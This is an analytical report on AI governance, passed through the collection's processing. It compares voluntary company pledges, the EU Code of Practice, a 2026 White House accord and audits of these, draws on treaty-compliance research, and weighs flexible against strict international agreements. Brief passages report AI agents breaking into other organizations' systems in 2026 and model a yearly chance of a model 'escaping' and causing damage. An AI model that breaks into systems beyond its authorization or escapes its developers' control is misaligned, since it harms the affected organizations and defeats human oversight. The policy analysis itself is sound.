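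The OECD doesn't grade the answers or check them against what each organization does. The process follows the pledge-and-review design but omits most of the review. That probably encourages companies to take part, because they risk little by describing their own practices in their own words. The shared questions still make it easier to compare companies and to notice when one changes or drops an answer.

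### The EU attaches a code to a law

Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, as it was for the Seoul commitments, but the Code is tied to a binding law. The AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic" risks. A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it meets those duties. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in some other way.

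The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and by early August more than two dozen companies had signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to meet the duties on transparency and copyright in its own way.

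Companies still write much of the content. In the passages METR quotes, each signatory defines its own tiers of systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

That last rule matters for Anthropic because the company no longer publicly promises to pause. As a signatory, it has still agreed not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it considers unacceptable. The harder case would be a company that called a risk acceptable because its rivals were already taking it.

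The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the duties are binding but only moderately precise. Unlike with the Seoul commitments, an authority can overrule a company's interpretation of them.

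### Six companies and the White House

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

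The accord describes four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
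3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that someone fixes the problems.

The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls.

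The companies have promised to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by the next date, 31 January 2027, but this doesn't commit them to having the controls themselves by then. Each company will only "aim" to have its board committee meet by that day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and have no audit result until much later.

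The accord names no auditors and has no technical standard for what they should test. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). If the forum writes the audit standard, the companies will have a large say in how strict their audits are.

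Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, so the two men can't have declined because they oppose all such promises.

An outside audit is still an improvement on most earlier pledges. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a control works, which nobody can learn from a company's website. But under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish them, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what the auditors found.

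The administration has also been secretive about its own reviews. In August 2026 it discussed a voluntary framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not release it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). There may be good security reasons to keep some tests secret, since an attacker could learn from a published test which capabilities to look for, but the reason for keeping the procedure itself secret is less clear.

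### An audit of the 2023 pledge

The September accord was the second White House pledge of its kind. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The commitments covered internal and external testing, information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change.

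*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful audit of that pledge. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers turned phrases from them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For instance, the commitment on social risks became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

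They then looked for evidence on each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company scored one if a document showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had joined only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. They may have tried harder, but they were also the large developers, which had the most to report.

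Companies scored by far the worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. A low score is hard to interpret because a company may have weak security, or strong security that it sensibly keeps quiet about. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the 11 also mostly don't develop their own models, so the commitment to protect weights never suited them.

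A score of 53 percent therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. It also doesn't measure how much companies changed their behavior, because a company gets the same point for a practice it had long before 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether anything changed. The 2026 accord comes closer to this advice by adding auditors but still leaves out the public reporting.

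### Grading the frameworks and the companies

Other researchers have graded the safety frameworks directly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scores the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter control of AI, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts assigns the grades using public documents and survey answers collected by the institute.

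| Audit | What it graded | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' public record on the 2023 pledge | 30 indicators | 13% to 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 criteria | 8% to 35% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Eight developers | 35 indicators in six areas | D− to C+ |

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 percent. A company at 20 percent could therefore more than double its score by copying its competitors, but the industry as a whole has not yet written down about half of what the researchers looked for. The items most often missing included numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear capability thresholds for pausing development.

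That last finding can be true even though METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks. METR recorded whether a framework has a passage on halting, while Stelling and colleagues graded how specific it was. A promise to stop if a risk proves too great counts in METR's tally without telling an engineer when to stop.

In the December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, got a D or just below. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI. Meta had scored at least 60 percent in the White House audit, which gave companies credit for rewarding people who find bugs and for labeling generated images. So a company can look safer when it is assessed against a pledge with many easy items than when it is examined more narrowly.

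Grades also depend on the graders' own views of what matters. The institute's position on AI is well known, and another panel might grade more leniently. But all three audits found large differences between companies that had made the same or similar promises.

### What a published document can show

A framework shows what a company is willing to be held to. Archived versions also let anyone see when a company lowers a threshold or removes a promise, which is how outsiders could describe Anthropic's revision so precisely. A missing framework is also informative, at least when the company had promised one.

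Documents show much less about what developers do. The clearest sign that a framework changed a company's behavior also comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for some models, including software that blocks dangerous biological and chemical content, though it was not certain that the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop these safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, but the safeguards exist and outsiders can try to get past them.

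Other promises have failed even though no document changed. At Bletchley in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Outsiders learned of this from journalists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all published frameworks before their models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026.

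The most important failures may leave no public trace. If a company gets a borderline test result and judges its model to be just below the threshold, its framework requires nothing further, and its published report may look the same as one from a company with a clearly safe model. Only someone who can see the raw results or rerun the test could distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's risk reports don't fully solve this problem, since the company judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of a report is required only in narrow circumstances.

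### Do self-chosen rules lead to law or delay it?

Anthropic argues that the voluntary frameworks helped shape legislation, and Williams and Freund agree. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code all require frontier developers to have a framework much like the ones companies had already invented. Lawmakers could see such documents were feasible, and companies that had already written one had less reason to object.

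According to METR, California's law also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, as well as inviting criticism. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a large developer.

But when a law enforces whatever a company has written, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, alongside its more ambitious scaling policy. The split is understandable, since most lawyers would advise against making a hopeful target a legal duty. As a result, though, the promises outsiders care about most may be in the document that no regulator enforces. California also lets a company change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

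The argument that voluntary rules delay law relies mainly on events in Washington. The companies that signed the 2023 pledge said they would follow it until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on frontier safety, and the 2026 accord says only that over time "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. British officials gave a small example in May 2024, when Computer Weekly asked when they would push for mandatory commitments and they replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

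None of this proves that Congress would have acted without the pledges. Anthropic blames a political climate that favored growth over regulation, and that climate would have existed anyway. In California and Brussels, lawmakers already wanted rules and drew on the companies' frameworks to write them. The frameworks seem to have made legislation easier where a majority supported it, and elsewhere to have given governments something to cite.

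If the auditors under the 2026 accord find weak controls and the results become public, Congress will have a reason to legislate and a tested procedure to copy. But if only the boards see the results, lawmakers will know little more about the companies' conduct than they did in 2023.

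## Do states do more over time when they choose the means?

Suppose the ten states' testing treaty has been in force for five years. The state with the old product law has formally complied whether its officials have sent in the same two-page report every year or have gone to the review meetings, borrowed test methods from the licensing state and started asking developers for results.

Supporters of flexible agreements expect states to join on easy terms and gradually do more, while critics doubt that they will do more. Scholars of international relations have argued about this since the early 1990s by studying treaties on arms, trade, money and pollution. There seems to be no comparable research on AI agreements, so most of the evidence has to come from those fields.

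### Why states break their promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They doubt that anyone could prove this, because a researcher would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the assumption is reasonable because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials have no time to reconsider every commitment each year, and bureaucracies are used to following rules.

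If that is right, most breaches have causes other than a decision to cheat. The treaty may be unclear, sometimes because negotiators who disagreed chose words that each side could read in its own way. The state may lack the staff, money or technical knowledge to do what it promised. Or the treaty may call for a large social or economic change that takes years, so a state that is only partway there looks as if it is failing. The remedies are then mostly practical, such as technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and open reporting, rather than punishment, which is expensive and which strong states can usually escape.

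This view fits AI agreements well. The Council of Europe's convention requires testing "where appropriate", which is unclear, and few governments employ anyone who could evaluate a frontier model.

But unclear wording also helps a government test how much it can get away with. Chayes and Chayes cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which required certain Soviet radars to be on the edge of the country. When the Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometers from the border, the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another about 700 kilometers from the border, and some observers thought American silence had encouraged it.

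Some breaches, such as those of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European agreement on air pollution, don't fit any of the three explanations. The protocol's wording was clear, the parties never disputed it, and they had enough time to comply. States with greater political capacity did not comply better than others.

### Playing easy pieces

Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign policy. He found only 40 interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and the government faced a serious choice about whether to keep it. The small number could mean that governments take their promises seriously, or that they rarely promise anything inconvenient.

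Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue for the second reading. They accept that states generally comply with treaties and that this takes little enforcement, but they think we can infer very little from this about how states would behave under harder agreements.

They compare treaties to school concerts. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier music, and counting mistakes wouldn't reveal that. In the same way, governments that can't enforce a demanding treaty may write an easy one and comply with it almost perfectly.

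Harder treaties need more enforcement, and a simple model of a tariff agreement shows why. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts. The prospect that the other country will return to high tariffs for a while deters cheating. In Downs and colleagues' calculation, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to protect a 5 percent cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can support a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern should hold wherever each party gains by cheating while the others comply.

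Downs and colleagues then look at what treaties had required. The second US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms limited launchers but let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides had planned. In trade, commitments became much deeper, and enforcement became stronger too. Under the old rules, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members had used sanctions only once. When governments created the World Trade Organization, they made retaliation automatic unless every member opposed it.

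They also found plenty of deliberate cheating in one ambitious treaty, the naval agreement that the great powers made in Washington after the First World War. A shortage of skilled shipbuilders could not explain the cheating. The treaty let countries convert some warships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came out closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

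Two parts of their case are weaker. They describe the Montreal Protocol as shallow because most of the cuts in CFCs came before ratification. That may be fair to the original target of halving consumption, but the parties later agreed to a complete phase-out, backed by trade limits and a fund. They also have to explain why the US and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in missiles and warheads around 1990 with few enforcement provisions. They answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the earlier arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any deep treaty that lacks enforcement to changed circumstances.

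The disagreement matters less for existing AI texts, which require so little that a government has hardly any reason to cheat. Help and reporting may well be enough for those. The disagreement would matter a great deal for an agreement that required a state to hold back its best model for three months when a rival might not hold back its own.

### Ten states that ratify and ten that don't

Suppose researchers want to know whether the testing treaty works, and compare its ten members with ten states that stayed out.

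| | Required testing before the treaty opened | Required testing five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Ten members | 7 | 9 |
| Ten outsiders | 2 | 3 |

After five years, 90 percent of members require testing, compared with 30 percent of outsiders. The two groups were already 50 percentage points apart before the treaty opened, because states that tested were more willing to join. Since then, two more members and one more outsider have begun requiring testing, so by this comparison the treaty led at most one additional state to do so.

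The treaty may not have caused even that state to require testing. Perhaps the state elected a government that cared about AI safety, which ratified the treaty but would have required testing without it. Researchers can't correct for this if they have no measure of how much a government cares. The table could also understate the treaty's effect, if some of the seven early testers introduced their rules because they expected to join.

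This selection problem should be especially bad for flexible agreements. When existing law counts as compliance, as it did for the EU under the AI convention, joining is easiest for states that don't need to change anything.

### The argument over the IMF

The most thorough attempt to solve the problem comes from research on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Members that accept the article, as most eventually do, promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Each government decides when to accept and can't take the promise back, and the IMF neither rewards acceptance directly nor punishes refusal. The rule itself is fixed, so this is not a fully flexible agreement. But the IMF records every year which members have restrictions, so researchers have far better data than they have on most treaties.

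Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries. After allowing for economic conditions, she estimated that a country had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments in a given year if it had not accepted the IMF's Article VIII, and a 69 percent chance if it had. She argues that governments comply to protect their reputation, because investors and traders see a government that breaks a formal promise as unreliable. She supports this with the finding that countries with a strong rule of law at home kept the promise more often, while democracy by itself made no difference. Pressure from the IMF is a less likely cause, since countries that borrowed from it restricted payments more.

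In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used the same data to look at what countries did before they accepted. In the last few years before acceptance, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, so most of the improvement came before the legal commitment. This fits IMF practice, since its staff usually encourage a country to remove its restrictions before accepting the article. Von Stein built a statistical model that allows for unmeasured causes of both steps, such as a government's belief in open markets. In that model, the commitment lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

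In her view, Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Qualifying for it takes enough effort that governments with no intention of complying stay out, so investors can treat acceptance as evidence that a government intends to comply, even if accepting doesn't change how any government behaves.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and lead them to try harder after joining, when a crisis makes restrictions tempting. If governments lift restrictions because they plan to accept the article, that change is also partly an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also showed that much of the gap between the two estimates came from technical choices, especially how to account for the passage of time in each model.

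They then tried a different method, matching. For the 66 countries that accepted the article, they looked for countries that had not accepted it but had the same recent history of restrictions and similar economies, openness to capital and trade membership. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after acceptance, those countries were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points, and matching can't correct for unmeasured differences between countries.

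*Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018), the latest of these reanalyses, allows for hidden causes but makes weaker assumptions about their statistical form than von Stein's model does. It found evidence for both effects.

| Analysis | How much less likely restrictions are after acceptance | How long the difference lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison of the yearly records | 50 points | Not applicable |
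| Simmons | 18 points on average, at most 27 | About five years |
| von Stein | 13 points | One year |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points in the year after acceptance | Not estimated |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 6 points | At least ten years |

If the last estimate is right, the commitment itself explains roughly an eighth of the raw difference between countries that accepted it and those that didn't. The effect is small, but even a small effect is worth having if it lasts a decade.

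An AI declaration may not even screen its signatories. The IMF looked at a country's policies before encouraging it to accept Article VIII, whereas nobody checked what a government was doing about AI before it signed at Bletchley or New Delhi. Investors also watch for payment restrictions because these cost them money, but it is hard to think of a group that would notice, let alone punish, a government that endorsed model testing and then did none.

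### What treaties achieve on average

One treaty article can't settle the matter, so Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to combine all the quantitative evidence. They published the result in 2022 under the title *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. According to the lead author's account on the website of Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, as the researchers explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

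Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in the other fields, including human rights and the environment, mostly did not. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in these other fields more effective.

This supports Downs and colleagues and is fairly discouraging for an AI agreement that relies on reports and discussion. It also limits how far the IMF studies apply to other fields, because Article VIII belongs to one of the two fields where treaties work best. But the synthesis gives the other side some support too. Where treaties did have effects, these seemed to come less through slow legal processes than through social pressure and changing norms, which is roughly how review meetings are supposed to work.

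The near-zero average probably understates how well some individual treaties worked, because it can include others that backfired. Most of the underlying studies also have the selection problem in some form, and combining them doesn't remove it. Researchers can only evaluate outcomes that someone has measured, which would leave out much of what an AI safety agreement is for, since a disaster that a treaty prevented wouldn't appear in the data.

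### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Pledge and review, which lets each party set even its own targets, gives the clearest test of whether review makes states do more. Experiments avoid selection bias because researchers, rather than participants, decide which groups get a review.

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes a game in which players chose a target for their group, announced individual pledges and then decided how much money to contribute to a shared benefit. Some groups also had a review process, modeled on the Paris Agreement, in which players could express approval or disapproval of one another. Review changed targets and pledges more than contributions, and any increase in average contributions was relatively small.

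The rules matter, though. In a different experiment, players also chose their own pledges, but the pledges took effect only if everyone accepted the whole set. This version made groups better off in every setting the researchers tried, apparently because players willing to cooperate could find out without risk whether others were willing too. Neither the Paris Agreement nor any AI text lets its members reject one another's pledges.

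Governments might respond more strongly to the prospect of embarrassment at home than players in a laboratory do to bad ratings from strangers. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested part of this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022). They asked national samples of Americans to consider countries that kept, partly kept or ignored their promises under the Paris Agreement, and randomly varied whether foreign governments criticized those countries.

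In experiments that measured opinions about a hypothetical case, foreign criticism raised public support for complying. The effect was largest when the country had done part of what it promised, and smaller when it had done nothing. A government could weaken the effect by defending its record, and Democrats responded more than Republicans did. Review may therefore help more where a government is already trying to comply than where it has decided not to. No study seems to have tested whether foreign criticism would have the same effect on AI promises. Voters can picture a missed emissions target, but a government accused of running too few tests on a model could answer in technical language that hardly anyone would follow.

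### Ten years of Paris pledges

The Paris Agreement gained members extremely fast, but their actions since joining are a better test. Every five years, each party must submit a pledge that goes further than its last. The pledges due in 2025 set targets for 2035.

Only 13 of the 195 parties met the 10 February 2025 deadline for pledges. They included the United States, where the outgoing Biden administration submitted a pledge a month before President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal. The UN climate secretariat then asked for pledges by September, in time for its annual summary, and 64 parties had submitted one by the end of that month. More followed before and during the November climate conference in Brazil, and no party faced a penalty for being late.

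The UN Environment Programme's 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* estimated what the pledges add up to. If every government did all it had promised, global emissions in 2035 would be about 15 percent below their 2019 level. Limiting warming to 2°C would take a cut of about 35 percent, and 1.5°C about 55 percent. The same report projected these levels of warming this century:

| What governments do | Projected warming |
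|---|---|
| Policies expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement | 3 to 3.5°C |
| Policies in place in 2025 | About 2.8°C |
| Full delivery of all pledges | 2.3 to 2.5°C |

Both sides of the dispute can cite these figures. Projected warming has fallen noticeably in ten years, and governments that once had no national target now revise one regularly. But policies still fall short of pledges, and pledges fall well short of the agreed goal. In the laboratory, promises also changed more than behavior.

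It is also unclear how much of the improvement the agreement caused, because nobody can observe the same decade without it. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper over that decade, largely for reasons that began before 2015, and many governments would have bought them anyway. But companies may have invested partly because they expected governments to tighten their targets.

Everyone can see how far these pledges fall short of the goal, but an AI agreement with equally weak results might look like a success, because no one could add up the testing plans and compare the total with a goal.

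### What governments did after signing AI texts

Governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 have since passed laws and set up testing institutes. The table lists seven of the more active signatories and what each already had under way.

| Signatory | After Bletchley | Already under way |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Adopted the AI Act in 2024, with incident reporting for the most powerful models | The Commission had proposed the act in April 2021 |
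| South Korea | Opened an institute in November 2024 and passed an AI law that December | A parliamentary subcommittee had approved an earlier bill in February 2023 |
| Japan | Opened an institute in February 2024 and passed a law without penalties in May 2025 | Japan had launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 |
| UK | Turned its AI taskforce into a permanent institute | The taskforce had £100 million from spring 2023 |
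| US | Set up an institute, which the Trump administration renamed and redirected in 2025 | The White House had obtained companies' pledges in July 2023 |
| Canada | Opened an institute in November 2024, but its AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | The government had introduced the bill in June 2022 |
| Australia | Announced an institute in November 2025, then dropped a plan for mandatory rules | The government had begun consulting on AI rules in June 2023 |

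The right-hand column closely resembles von Stein's finding about the IMF. In each case, the government had started work on AI policy before it signed. The two strongest laws, in the EU and South Korea, came from proposals that predate the declaration, and both would probably exist without it.

The AI safety institutes are more likely to be a real effect of the agreements. No government had one before the Bletchley summit, and within about a year at least six did. The British and American governments announced theirs around the time of the summit. After the Seoul summit, a government that wanted to join the institutes' network had a reason to create a body that could. But ChatGPT had alarmed governments when it appeared a year before Bletchley, so several might have opened institutes in 2024 anyway. They could also have copied Britain without signing anything.

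Australia may be the clearest case of a signature changing what a government did. It endorsed the Seoul statement on testing institutes in May 2024 but took another 18 months to set one up, while most other signatories had one. Campaigners cited the statement when they pressed the government to catch up. This is the sort of social pressure that supporters of flexible agreements have in mind. It produced an institute, which is fairly cheap, but did not stop the government from abandoning mandatory rules a week later.

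Incident reporting has spread least. The EU's act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission. South Korea's law requires developers of very large models to have a system for handling safety incidents and to report on it to the ministry. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents, without having signed any of the international texts.

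No published study seems to have estimated whether signing an international AI declaration or treaty changed what a government did. This would be difficult to estimate for the Bletchley Declaration because nearly every government with a significant AI industry signed it, leaving few non-signatories for comparison. The declaration also committed signatories to so little that a researcher would struggle to say what counts as compliance. The Council of Europe's convention is more specific, but its reporting duties don't begin until it enters into force.

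## Is a flexible agreement fast and strong enough for frontier AI?

Most governments that signed AI texts have continued policies they had already begun. That may not be enough, because the dangers may grow quickly and a model built in one country can do harm in all the others. A UN scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

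### Shared aims first, limits later

The ozone treaties are a good precedent for starting with a loose agreement. In 1985 governments promised only to cooperate, and 30 months later they agreed to specific cuts. President Macron described AI policy in similar terms just before the Paris Call, when he told a French newspaper that governments were creating the beginnings of frontier AI regulation (Journal du Net, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants*, 2026).

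The best reason to begin with a flexible agreement is that nobody yet knows which tests would show that a model is safe. A treaty that had fixed the tests in 2023 might now require governments to run quick biology tests that most frontier models pass. A flexible agreement at least gets officials to meet and compare methods while they learn what to restrict.

However, AI diplomacy has moved more slowly than ozone diplomacy did. In May 2024 ministers in Seoul promised to work on thresholds for severe risk. By the time of the Paris Call, almost exactly as long had passed as between the two ozone treaties, and governments had not agreed on any threshold. The ozone negotiators had a quantity they could measure and an industry that expected to sell substitutes. AI negotiators have neither, so they can't assume that limits will follow automatically.

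### Limits first, relaxation later

Finke would reverse the order and put restrictions first. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI progress is fast and exponential, so a first stage without restrictions is far more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a danger that grows each year by a tenth of its starting level would be 1.5 times as large after five years of talks, while one that doubles each year would be 32 times as large.

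In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China immediately cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model. A new organization has five years to propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties can't agree on them, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A party could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to respond.

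Some of the people building frontier AI share the worry about speed. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies asked Washington to support international work on tools to "pace" development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand, according to Fortune. A month earlier OpenAI had called for an international organization that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted by Gizmodo.

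Finke's order saves time only once the treaty exists. He assumes that the US and China have already signed, and does not estimate how long that would take. Agreements that required the most from the largest powers, such as the nuclear test ban, have been among the slowest to take effect. Finke also warns that under any fixed term, developers who expect the cap to lapse could spend the final months preparing for a burst of training.

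The speed argument is therefore a good criticism of loose agreements that never tighten, but a much weaker reason to think a strict agreement would arrive sooner.

### Two drafts with uniform limits

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so they want governments to prevent anyone from building one, possibly for decades.

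Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder option, a conditional treaty that would let developers keep building powerful models under close oversight unless the overseers found the risks unacceptable.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Rigorous oversight above a computation threshold |
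| Who decides | A council that starts with the US and China | A network of AI safety institutes that can pause development |
| What they check | Where AI chips are and what they are doing; whether anyone is doing banned research | Models, information security and company governance |
| What states still choose | How to use existing models and regulate small ones; some of their own methods of checking others | Rules for models below the threshold and, presumably, how to give their institutes legal power |

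The ban would cover training runs that use at least a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU's extra duties. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, already used four or five times the ban's threshold. People could keep using current AI, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because better algorithms make a model more capable for the same amount of computation. They would require any group of more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. That rule would cover many university laboratories and small companies as well as the frontier developers.

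Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest plan, acknowledge its drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of better AI, the US would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments could abuse the powers involved. They also accept that the political will does not exist today, and they describe a staged route to the full agreement in which governments would start with more limited commitments.

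The conditional treaty has a different weakness. The institutes would have to base their decisions on immature tests. As Anthropic found with biology, a model can pass a test without anyone knowing whether it is dangerous. When tests are this ambiguous, the burden of proof could matter more than the choice of tests. If the institute has to prove danger, the developer can go ahead, but it has to wait if it must supply positive evidence of safety, as Miotti and Wasil propose in a paper that Scholefield and colleagues review.

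### When does the least careful country decide for everyone?

Scher and colleagues want uniform limits because they think cautious countries can't protect themselves by acting alone. They estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the US and China would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up.

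A flexible agreement works poorly when the weakest participant's effort determines everyone's safety, but only some AI risks are like this. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the problem in 1983 with an island where each family builds the stretch of sea wall on its own land, and the lowest stretch determines how badly everyone floods.

Many harms from AI fall mostly within one country. A state that tests its welfare ministry's AI system for wrongly rejected claims protects its own people, whatever its neighbors do.

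Accidents at AI companies can hurt people abroad, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but each careful developer makes such accidents less likely. Suppose each of the ten states has one frontier developer. A careless developer has a 10 percent chance each year that a model escapes and causes serious damage, while a careful one has a 1 percent chance. If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.99ᶜ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᶜ, where c is the number of states with careful developers.

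| Careful states | Chance of at least one serious escape in a year | Can an attacker find an unguarded model? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | Yes |
| 5 | 44% | Yes |
| 9 | 18% | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | No |

When nine of ten states are careful, the risk of an escape falls by almost three-quarters, even though the tenth has changed nothing. A flexible agreement that improves most developers' behavior is well worth having in this case.

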